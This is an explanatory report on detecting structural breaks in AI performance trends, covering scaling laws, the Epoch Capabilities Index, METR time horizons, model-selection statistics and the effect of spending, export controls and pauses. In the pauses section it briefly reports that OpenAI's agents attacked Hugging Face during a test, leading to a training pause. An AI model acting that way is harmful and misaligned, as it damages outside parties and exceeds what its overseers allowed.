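# Structural breaks and regime changes in forecasts of AI performance

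## Scaling laws, trends over time and structural breaks

Most quantitative forecasts of AI performance start from a curve fitted to past results, with either the computing power used to train each model or its release date on the horizontal axis. The forecaster then extends the curve beyond the last point. This works as long as the process that produced the results stays the same. A *structural break* is a lasting change in the parameters of a fitted relation, such as its level or slope. After a break, the extended curve describes a process that no longer exists. The term comes from econometrics, where David Hendry argued that unstable coefficients often cause forecasts to fail and that forecasters should therefore routinely test for stability. The history of AI includes many events that could have caused breaks, such as new training methods and surges of investment.

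### Performance against computing power

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance, usually its prediction error, to its size, training data or computing power. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic version as

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and C is the computing power spent on training ("compute"), counted in arithmetic operations. L∞ is a floor, the loss that would remain however much compute the developer added. The rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows, and the exponent α sets how fast. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early systematic study, had no floor in its equations, so the loss they predicted could fall to zero.

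Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives

log(L − L∞) = log A − α · log C

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. Some invented numbers show it at work. Take a floor of 1.7, A = 1 and α = 0.1, and measure compute in multiples of the smallest training run:

| Compute | Loss | Loss minus floor | log₁₀ (loss minus floor) | log₁₀ (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.431 |
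| 10 | 2.49 | 0.79 | −0.1 | 0.397 |
| 100 | 2.33 | 0.63 | −0.2 | 0.368 |
| 1,000 | 2.20 | 0.50 | −0.3 | 0.343 |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the fourth column by 0.1. The last column falls by 0.034, then 0.029, then 0.025, so someone who forgets the floor will see the line flatten and may mistake this for a break. Progress also takes a lot of compute when the exponent is small, as it is in many language-model experiments. Here, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss only from 2.70 to 2.20.

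The best-known scaling laws, as *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes them, give the loss in terms of the two things a developer can scale in practice, the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the size of the training dataset D. Choosing the N and D that give the lowest loss for each compute budget then gives a law for loss in terms of compute. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) uses the rule of thumb that compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens (word fragments) would take about 1.2 × 10²² operations. Such laws hold over large but finite ranges, and some curves follow a *broken* power law, whose exponent changes at a certain scale.

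### From the calendar to performance

A *performance trend* is a curve fitted to performance against calendar time. The date itself does nothing to a model, of course. What changes from year to year is how much developers spend and how good their chips are, which together determine how much compute they have. Meanwhile researchers find algorithms that get more out of each operation. The chain runs

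time → spending and hardware → computing power and algorithms → performance

and a performance trend bundles every link of it into one slope.

The scaling law makes the bundling explicit. Write K for algorithmic efficiency, so that a training run with compute C does as well as a run with compute C × K would have done under the old methods. If compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor k, then log(L − L∞) falls every year by

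α × (log g + log k)

With α = 0.1, compute growing fourfold a year and efficiency growing two-and-a-half-fold, the yearly fall is 0.1 × log₁₀(10), or 0.1, which gives a straight line when plotted against time. Suppose investors lose patience and compute stops growing. The yearly fall drops to 0.1 × log₁₀(2.5), or about 0.04. This breaks the performance trend but not the scaling law, because new models plotted against C × K still fall on the old line. A slowdown in research, which lowers k, would bend the trend in the same way. A change in α would break both the trend and the scaling law. A plot of performance over time therefore cannot show on its own which of these changes caused a break.

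OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the later part of the chain similarly. Inputs (compute, data, human labour and coding agents) go into research, which turns them into model capabilities. The agents are also an output of this research. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 their success rate on research tasks of two to four human working hours rose from 23% to 46%. If better models speed up the research that produces better models, the slope of the capability trend can rise a little every month without the process changing on any particular date.

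### Breaks and smooth acceleration

A *level shift* is a one-time jump in a series that doesn't change its slope. A *slope change* is a lasting change in the series' growth rate. A *regime* is a period of time or range of scale over which one set of parameters holds. The table below shows an invented yearly score under four scenarios, with any break falling between years 4 and 5.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
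|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Level shift | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 23 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| Slope change | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
| Smooth acceleration | 10 | 11.5 | 13.5 | 16 | 19 | 22.5 | 26.5 | 31 |

The second series gains 2 points a year both before and after its single jump of 7 points. The third gains 2 points a year in its first regime and 4 in its second. The fourth gains 1.5 points in the first year, and its yearly gain then grows by half a point each year. One set of parameters describes all eight years of the fourth series, so it has no break. But it stays within 1.5 points of the third series, and with ordinary measurement noise nobody could tell the two apart by eye.

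Whether a series has a break also depends on the curve one expects it to follow. The yearly values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 speed up if one expects a constant yearly gain, but they form a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

Whether AI progress appears to show a level shift or a change in rate can depend on which models are plotted, a choice made before any statistical test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that public models alone could support a level shift, with a step at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and the company's rate of progress otherwise unchanged. But he thinks that reading fails once Anthropic's unreleased internal models are included, and that the rate itself has risen.

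### Two measures of performance

Loss is a poor measure of what a model can do for its users, and most forecasts of AI performance over time use other measures. Two of these recur throughout this subject.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a single score per model, which Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates from results on 41 benchmarks, or standardised tests. Single benchmarks wear out. As Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out, most of them saturate within months or years of their introduction, after which they no longer separate good models from better ones. Their method joins benchmarks together through the models that took several of them. Each model gets a capability, each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, and the expected score is

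1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores change around that point. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

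The size of a point is arbitrary, since Epoch AI fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A slope of 14 points a year therefore means nothing in isolation, as Epoch AI explains, whereas a rise from 7 to 14 points a year would mean that progress had doubled in speed. The estimation uses no information about release dates or compute, so it does not impose a smooth trend or a bend, which helps when looking for breaks. One drawback is that old values can move slightly when new results arrive, because Epoch AI fits all the scores jointly.

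The *time horizon* comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people on software and research tasks that ranged from seconds to many hours, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted to each agent

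probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

where t is the human time for the task. When t equals h the probability is one half, so h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The unit is minutes or hours of human work. It is easy to misread as the time for which an AI can run unattended, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against that reading: the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

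Kwa and colleagues found horizons of 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025, a 3,300-fold increase, or between eleven and twelve doublings. A linear axis can't show both ends of that range legibly, so METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date. Equal vertical distances on that plot represent equal multiples, so a straight line means a constant doubling time, and if the line gets steeper, the doubling time has shortened. The line that Kwa and colleagues fitted had a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. At that rate, a one-hour horizon becomes two hours after 207 days and eight hours after 621.

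However, equal multiples of task length need not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, using the data to estimate how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. The resulting curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A steady improvement in underlying ability would therefore appear on METR's plot as faster progress between 2 and 30 minutes.

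The tasks have changed too. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

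When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. If that ratio still holds, 14 points a year is close to three doublings a year.

### Fitting lines and comparing them

*Least squares*, the usual way to fit a line to points, picks the line with the smallest *residual sum of squares*, which is the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. For the slope-change series in the table above, the best single line rises 3.2 points a year, a rate the series had in neither regime, and the residual sum of squares is 10.5. It is also 10.5 for the smoothly accelerating series, so a poor fit is evidence against a straight line but not, by itself, evidence of a break.

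Epoch AI fits its trend to the *reasoning models* in the *frontier series*, which consists of models that each set a new best score when released. Developers train reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning (training by reward), to work through a problem at length before answering. The line through 13 such models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the earlier non-reasoning frontier. This difference is behind the much-discussed claim that progress accelerated in 2024. Extended to 1 January 2027, the line reaches 170, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. The interval allows for error in the scores and for the scatter of models around the line, but not for a change in slope.

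Adding a bend to a line can never worsen its best fit, because the fit can always set the bend to zero. A comparison of residual sums of squares alone would therefore favour breaks even in pure noise. The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) charges for the extra freedom. For n points and a model with k parameters it is, up to a constant,

n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n)

where RSS is the residual sum of squares, and the model with the lower value wins. A line that may bend once, at whatever date fits best, has two more parameters than a straight one: the second slope and the date. With 8 points, it has to cut the residual sum of squares by about 41% to win. With 23 points, the number in Epoch AI's two frontier series together, a cut of 24% is enough.

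A lower BIC still shows only which of the candidate models describes the past better. The tests need to show whether the process changed and whether the change matters for the forecast, and the two answers can differ. Continued to year 9, the slope-change series and the smoothly accelerating one both reach 36, so a forecaster who needs only next year's value doesn't need to know what caused the speed-up. By year 12 they reach 48 and 54 respectively, a difference equal to a year and a half of progress at the slope-change series' current rate.

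## What breakthroughs, spending surges and policy changes do to a fitted curve

When a forecaster fits one line across a structural break, the algebra of least squares shows exactly what goes wrong. Suppose a break divides n points into n₁ earlier and n₂ later ones. Let b₁ and b₂ be the slopes of separate lines through the two groups, and let t̄₁, t̄₂, ȳ₁ and ȳ₂ be the groups' average dates and scores. Write S₁ and S₂ for the sum of squared distances between each group's dates and their average, and S for the same sum over all the points together. A single line through everything then has the slope

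b = (S₁/S) × b₁ + (S₂/S) × b₂ + (W/S) × (ȳ₂ − ȳ₁)/(t̄₂ − t̄₁)

where W = (n₁ × n₂/n) × (t̄₂ − t̄₁)². The three weights add up to 1. The last term is the slope of a line joining the two groups' averages, and it gets about three quarters of the weight when the break falls in the middle of evenly spaced data.

Any jump at the break enters through that last term. If the later line starts J points above where the earlier line would have been, the jump adds J/(t̄₂ − t̄₁) to the slope between the averages, as if it would keep recurring. With evenly spaced data over T years and a jump a fraction p of the way through, the fitted slope rises by roughly 6 × p × (1 − p) × J/T. The increase is largest when the jump is in the middle of the period and small when it is near either end.

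Two of the invented eight-year series from the previous section show the consequences. In both, S₁ and S₂ are 5, W is 32 and S is 42. The "actual" column shows the values if the later regime continues.

| Series | True yearly gain | Slope of single line | 95% confidence interval | Forecast for year 12 | Actual for year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | 2, then 2 | 2.95 | 2.4 to 3.5 | 41.6 | 37 |
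| Slope change | 2, then 4 | 3.19 | 2.7 to 3.7 | 43.4 | 48 |

The single line overshoots after the jump and undershoots after the speed-up, so correcting it requires knowing which kind of break occurred.

The confidence intervals are more misleading than the slopes, because neither interval contains a rate at which its series ever grew. The usual formula for the interval assumes that the points scatter independently around one true line. When a series has a break, several points in a row fall on one side of the fitted line, then several on the other. Collecting more points per year would only narrow the interval around a rate at which the series never grew.

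A single line fitted across a structural break can come close to the current rate of progress by luck. In Epoch AI's September 2026 ECI table, scores rise by 2.3 points a year across the five models that set records between March 2023 and June 2024, and by 14.2 across the thirteen reasoning models that set records afterwards. A single line through all eighteen rises by 13.6 points a year, close to the current rate only because a jump between the two periods happened to offset the slow early years. The two separate lines are about 8 points apart on 12 September 2024, when the first of the thirteen came out, and this jump accounts for 3.4 of the 13.6 points. Without it, the single line would have risen by 10.2 points a year.

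### A forecast made just before a break

The opposite failure needs no mistake by the forecaster. Imagine someone fitting a line in the summer of 2024, with only the models up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet to go on:

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.51 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.61 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 |
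| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 |

The least-squares line puts the index at 133.2 on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that day, scores 162.5. That is 29 points above the line, or about two years of progress at the new rate. At 2.3 points a year, the index would have reached 162.5 in 2039.

A careful forecaster would have included a 90% prediction interval, which the standard formula puts at 126 to 141. That formula allows for the uncertainty in a slope estimated from five points but not for a structural break, and the actual score was more than nine standard errors above the forecast.

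A longer history would have improved the forecast. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI took the index back to December 2021 and estimated a slope of 8.3 points a year before a break in April 2024. Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, that slope gives about 146 for June 2026, a miss of 16 points instead of 29. Epoch AI chose the break date using later data that a forecaster in 2024 would not have had, but this makes little difference, since a straight line through the nine record-setting models in that table up to May 2024 has the same slope and gives 147.

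The extra history is weaker data, though. Much of the steeper slope comes from four models released between December 2021 and March 2022, during which the best score rose from 104 to 119. Epoch AI had to relax its data requirements to include models that old, and it advises caution about their scores. The forecast that uses them is better but still misses by more than a year of progress. The section on forecasting after a break covers how much history to use in general.

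### Better algorithms

The chain from time to performance runs through computing power and algorithms, and a shock can enter at either. Algorithms are the harder one to measure, because nobody can read efficiency off an invoice. The usual approach infers it from results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected test losses for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law with the date added:

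L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a × (Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b × (Y − Y₀))

As before, N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the floor, Y the publication date and Y₀ a reference year. The constants a and b set how quickly new methods make parameters and data, respectively, more effective. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the previous section's notation, algorithmic efficiency K grew by a factor k of about 2.7 a year, with a corresponding interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

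Progress is smooth in this formula because a and b are constants. To look for a break, Ho and colleagues let the rate differ before and after a cutoff year and tried each cutoff from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, usually only slightly, but the difference was pronounced with a cutoff at the start of 2017. The transformer, the design behind almost all later language models, appeared that year. The researchers still did not call this strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and they warned that their test could miss smaller changes.

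They also estimated that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), equal to almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. If that saving had been the same for small and large models, the transformer would count as a level shift in efficiency.

Experiments suggest it was not the same. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without certain innovations and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most individual changes reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

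Then they compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss (the part above the floor) of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The two designs had different exponents, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. By contrast, a transformer without the refinements made after 2017 had nearly the same exponent as a modern one.

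When extended to the compute budgets of 2023, these curves give a 3,360-fold saving in compute since the LSTM. The transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of that saving on a logarithmic scale. At small budgets, the total saving might be only 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress is less steady than the smooth exponential suggests, with long periods of refinement between rare design changes.

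For a performance trend, the effect on k matters more. If a new method has a larger exponent, its advantage over the old one rises with some power of compute, so K grows every year simply because developers spend more. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of one fixed modern design trained with compute that grows along the historical path, by a factor of about 4.1 a year. Without any new invention, its efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but it doesn't rise at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

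The previous section's example of investors losing patience assumed that k would stay at 2.5 when compute stopped growing, so that progress would slow to 40% of its old rate. If all of k came from methods whose advantage depends on scale, progress would stop altogether. To forecast the effect of a spending freeze, one has to assume how much of k depends on scale, and the evidence from both available studies is too weak to settle how much. Ho and colleagues used historical data in which better algorithms and larger budgets arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues separated them by experiment, but with models of at most 29 million parameters, and their large estimates are extrapolations over many orders of magnitude. Their conclusion that two changes dominate still held when they varied the gap between the exponents by 25% either way. The direction of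 their result is therefore more certain than its size, and k probably depends on compute to some extent.

### More money and more chips

The history of training compute contains both kinds of break. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the compute behind 123 milestone systems and divided the record like this:

| Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
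|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952 to 2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| Regular scale | 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Large scale | September 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |

The change around 2010, when deep learning took off, is a change in slope with no visible jump, and moving its date to 2012 barely alters the results. The large-scale group looks more like a level shift. It begins with DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo, two to three orders of magnitude above the older trend, and Sevilla and colleagues attribute this to large corporations with larger budgets. The regular-scale trend continued as before.

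The evidence for this third era is the weakest. Sevilla and colleagues chose the large-scale systems by intuition, then justified the choice with a statistical threshold. When they looked only at record-setting systems, growth was equally fast before and after September 2015.

The treatment of this group strongly affects the most famous compute forecast. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5 times a year. Two months later, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at this rate would soon become unaffordable. Growth then slowed greatly. Sevilla and colleagues recount Alex Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017, whereas doubling every 3.4 months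 would have multiplied compute by about 450 over those two and a half years.

Lyzhov took this as a stall. Sevilla and colleagues think both findings came from fitting one trend to a small sample that mixed two trends. On their reading, the 3.4-month figure contains the pooling error described above. A few very expensive systems near the end of the period made the fitted line steeper, so a one-off increase in budgets looked like a permanent growth rate. The next few years then looked like stagnation because they were measured from the top of that increase. Later data fit this explanation better than a lasting stall. Epoch AI has since recommended 4 to 5 times a year as the summary of recent growth in training compute. Carey may still be right about affordability, since growth of 11.5 times a year did not last on either account.

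Rising spending accounts for part of this growth. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Better hardware and longer training runs can raise compute faster than cost.

A surge in spending also doesn't necessarily produce an equally large change in the performance trend. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that chipmakers added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Despite this large change in the growth of chip supply, Epoch AI describes training compute for frontier language models with a single growth rate of 5 times a year since 2020. Companies also use chips to serve customers and run experiments, so chip sales can surge without an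 obvious change in the growth of the largest training runs.

### Export controls and pauses

Policy can change the inputs to AI development, model release dates, or both. Chip export controls affect inputs. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which directly limits how many of them Chinese developers can buy.

In Epoch AI's breakdown of training-compute growth, using more chips accounted for about 40% of the growth for the ten most compute-intensive models and 48% for the top five. Suppose compute has been growing 4.5-fold a year and a developer's chip count suddenly stops rising, while chips keep improving and training runs keep getting longer. By a rough calculation using the 40% share, compute growth falls to about 2.5-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency continues to grow 2.5-fold a year, reducible loss keeps falling, but the yearly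 fall in its logarithm is a quarter smaller.

Public data cannot show whether this happened. Epoch AI's ECI table contains no Chinese models from before 2023, so there is no earlier trend to compare against. The ECI gap between the best Chinese model and the overall frontier was 3 points when DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, 8 points when Qwen3.7-Max came out in May 2026 and 5 points when Kimi K3 came out that July. Each score is uncertain by 2 or 3 points.

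DeepSeek's V3 shows how better algorithms can offset a shortage of compute. The Chinese company trained it on Nvidia's H800, a chip modified to comply with the first export controls. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth of its rough estimate for GPT-4. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and scored 7 points higher on the index. If the compute needed for a given result halves every 8.4 months, it falls by a factor of between five and six in 21 months, so ordinary algorithmic progress would account for most of the saving. V3 is not evidence that the controls had no effect, since nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with more chips.

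The pauses of 2026 affected training and release dates. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused part of the reinforcement-learning training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. In late September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

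If every release after some date comes d years late and nothing else changes, a trend with slope b drops by b × d and then continues at the same slope. At 14 points a year, a two-week delay lowers the trend by about half a point, which is too little to notice. The lower edge of Epoch AI's 90% interval for 1 January 2027 is 3.7 points below the trend, so all frontier releases would have to come about three months late to reach it. One company's pause wouldn't usually cause that, because a competitor can set the next record, though OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records since September 2024.

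A shelved release is even harder to detect. In a frontier series, a delay leaves a gap rather than a low score, and gaps carry no weight in a least-squares fit. The company also still has the model, which may speed up work on its successor. If the successor comes out on schedule, the delay may not affect the public trend at all. An open-ended halt to training, by contrast, would reduce the inputs themselves and could lower the slope for as long as it lasted.

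Export controls and pauses could also slow algorithmic progress indirectly. Gundlach and colleagues point out that if the large gains come from methods that show their advantage only at scale, limits on compute, including regulatory ones, make those methods harder to discover as well as to use.

### When a law in compute survives

Plotting performance against compute instead of time removes the effects of some of these shocks but not others. The table uses the simple law L − L∞ = A × C^(−α).

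| Shock | Effect on the trend over time | Effect on the law in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute starts to grow faster or slower | Slope change | None, within the range already tested |
| Releases slip by a fixed delay | Level shift | None |
| A new method saves the same share of compute at every scale | Level shift | Same exponent, lower curve |
| A new method has a larger exponent | Slope change if compute keeps growing | New exponent |

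The first two rows are the reason to prefer a scaling law in compute. A change in spending or release dates doesn't move a model off the curve if the developer uses the same methods and stays within the range of scale where somebody has checked the law. A spending surge can push training runs beyond that range, where the curve may bend.

In the third row, the forecaster can keep the law by plotting loss against C × K, as in the previous section. This is partly circular, because researchers estimate K by asking how much compute the old method would have needed to match the new one, so a new model is bound to fall on the old curve once adjusted for K. The adjustment supports the law only if a K measured at one scale also predicts results at another. The refinements to the transformer after 2017 roughly pass this test in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. The switch from LSTMs to transformers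 fails it, because K was 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at another. That case belongs in the fourth row, and no single correction factor can repair the old law.

The table leaves out gains that a law for training loss does not directly predict, such as those from the shift to reasoning models. In a 2025 estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues, Ho and Berg put that shift at the equivalent of ten times more pre-training compute. The loss law for pre-training could have held perfectly through 2024 while ECI scores rose above their old trend.

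Even a scaling law that continues to hold can predict performance at a given date only when combined with a forecast of compute. Suppose a forecaster in 2018 had the correct scaling law, with an exponent of 0.1, and extrapolated OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time for compute. For the largest model two and a half years later, the forecaster would have assumed 450 times more compute, when the actual increase was 1.5 times, and predicted a reducible loss more than 40% too low.

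## Choosing a performance measure and ruling out changes in the measuring instrument

A fitted curve can bend even when nothing about AI development has changed. The forecaster may have picked a scale that creates the bend or an unlucky selection of models, or the evaluators may have changed the test partway through. Forecasters have to check for all of these before a statistical test for a structural break is very informative.

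### The scale on the vertical axis

In the invented slope-change series from the first section, the yearly gain doubles after year 4. On a logarithmic axis, though, a straight line representing growth of 18% a year passes within about 4% of every value, so with ordinary measurement noise, someone who plotted logarithms would see no break.

Strictly speaking, the bend is still there. If f is the transformation, the slope becomes f′(y) × dy/dt. The score y is the same just before and just after a sharp bend, so f′(y) is the same too, and the slope still doubles at that point. The logarithm flattens the curve within each regime, which roughly offsets the doubling over the whole period. A smooth change of scale can therefore remove a gradual acceleration completely, but it can hide a sharp bend only if the data are sparse or noisy. Removing a sharp bend exactly requires a scale that also bends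 at that score.

To say that progress sped up, one needs a scale on which a one-point step always means the same gain in capability, and nobody has such a scale for AI. Test results rank models fairly well, but they don't reliably measure how much better one model is than another. Similarly, a student who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test isn't necessarily 50% better at maths than one who gets 4.

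The time horizon is measured in real units, minutes, but comparing gains in minutes still gives strange results. METR's estimates are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6, so in minutes the gain from one version to the next was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. Plotting the logarithm avoids this conclusion. Another reason to use it is that the time people need seems to grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so equal multiples of time may be closer to equal steps in difficulty.

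The ECI gets its units from the S-shaped curve that links capability to benchmark scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of progress and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other S-shaped curves fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. The overall upward trend would probably remain, since a model's index value has a correlation of about 0.97 with its rank. The method also assumes that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, we can't tell from the data whether models are improving faster or improving steadily on changing benchmarks.

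A third candidate measure shows a bend at a different date. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing models by log-perplexity, which is essentially the pre-training loss. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better on this measure than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Log-perplexity does not capture the gains from reasoning training, which dominated those three years at OpenAI.

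OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method needs 10% fewer tokens for the same text, an equally good model has an 11% higher loss per token, which would hide real progress. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible. OpenAI admits that the sample of test text was small.

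Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real work tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from index scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than such extrapolations predict. This is good evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as a measure of useful work. It is weaker evidence about the rate of progress, because researchers probably give harder jobs to better models, which would hold down the success rate.

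### One artefact or two confirmations

The ECI and the time horizon both appear to speed up in 2024, but they may not confirm each other, because there is a serious argument that the same artefact explains both speed-ups.

Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as a wave of new benchmarks, most of which tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which these models are especially good at. Because the ECI has only one dimension, it would count part of this specific strength as general capability. It would also give the new benchmarks steeper slopes, and benchmarks released since 2024 do have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones.

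Similarly, roughly the shortest quarter of the tasks in METR's suite are single steps in software work, while most of the others require many steps in sequence. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 99% to 99.5%, its success rate rises by half a percentage point on a one-step task, but from 37% to 61% on a hundred-step task. Steady improvement in per-step reliability would therefore look like faster progress once models had mastered the short tasks. In METR's data, the share of tasks solved does start to rise faster at about 25%, where the short tasks run out.

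Other evidence supports the same conclusion for the time horizon. As the first section described, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI. METR's estimate for Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, was about 4 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 40 minutes for o1, released that December. The frontier therefore moved through most of this range in 2024, the same year that the trend appears to bend.

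A reader replied to the artefact argument by asking what would test it, and suggested re-estimating the ECI in several ways:

- replace the logistic curve with another common curve
- score each model only on benchmarks that existed before it
- let a benchmark's slope depend on whether it came out before or after the model

The argument's proponent expects the acceleration to persist when a different curve is fitted and to weaken only mildly when the newer benchmarks are left out. This is a big concession, because leaving them out should remove the bend if they had created all of it. He would still not count the acceleration's persistence as proof that it is real, partly because the smaller dataset would have less statistical power, but he would take its disappearance as strong evidence for an artefact.

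WeirdML is a single benchmark, so a break in its scores cannot come from joining old tests to new ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML. This is what we would expect if the speed-up were an artefact of joining tests, but it does not settle the question. WeirdML gives models no access to external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this setup. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a real break could easily go undetected.

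Even if the newer benchmarks did give reasoning more weight in the index, that might be appropriate, because the work people want from frontier models may depend more on reasoning than it did in 2023. The artefact explanation is more convincing for the time horizon than for the ECI, because two separate features of the time-horizon scale fall where they could produce a bend. Nobody has shown that it explains the whole bend in either case.

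### Which models to plot

A frontier series, which keeps only record-setting models, suits a question about the best available AI. However, selecting models this way makes the errors dependent on one another, and the usual tests assume independence.

A record score reflects both ability and luck. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the best of four equally capable models will score 2.1 points too high on average, and the best of sixteen will score 3.5 points too high. Releasing sixteen models instead of four can therefore raise the measured frontier by about a point and a half without any improvement in AI. A lucky record also delays the next one. If true capability rises by 14 points a year, a record that is 3 points too high will prevent accurately measured successors from setting a new one for about two and a half months.

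Some analysts instead carry the best score forward and record it every day until another model beats it. This inflates the sample without adding information, since most days only repeat the previous value. With 23 separate records, adding a bend to the trend must reduce the residual sum of squares by 24% to achieve a lower BIC, but expanding those records into 1,100 daily values lowers the required reduction to 1.3%, because the BIC counts every day as a new observation.

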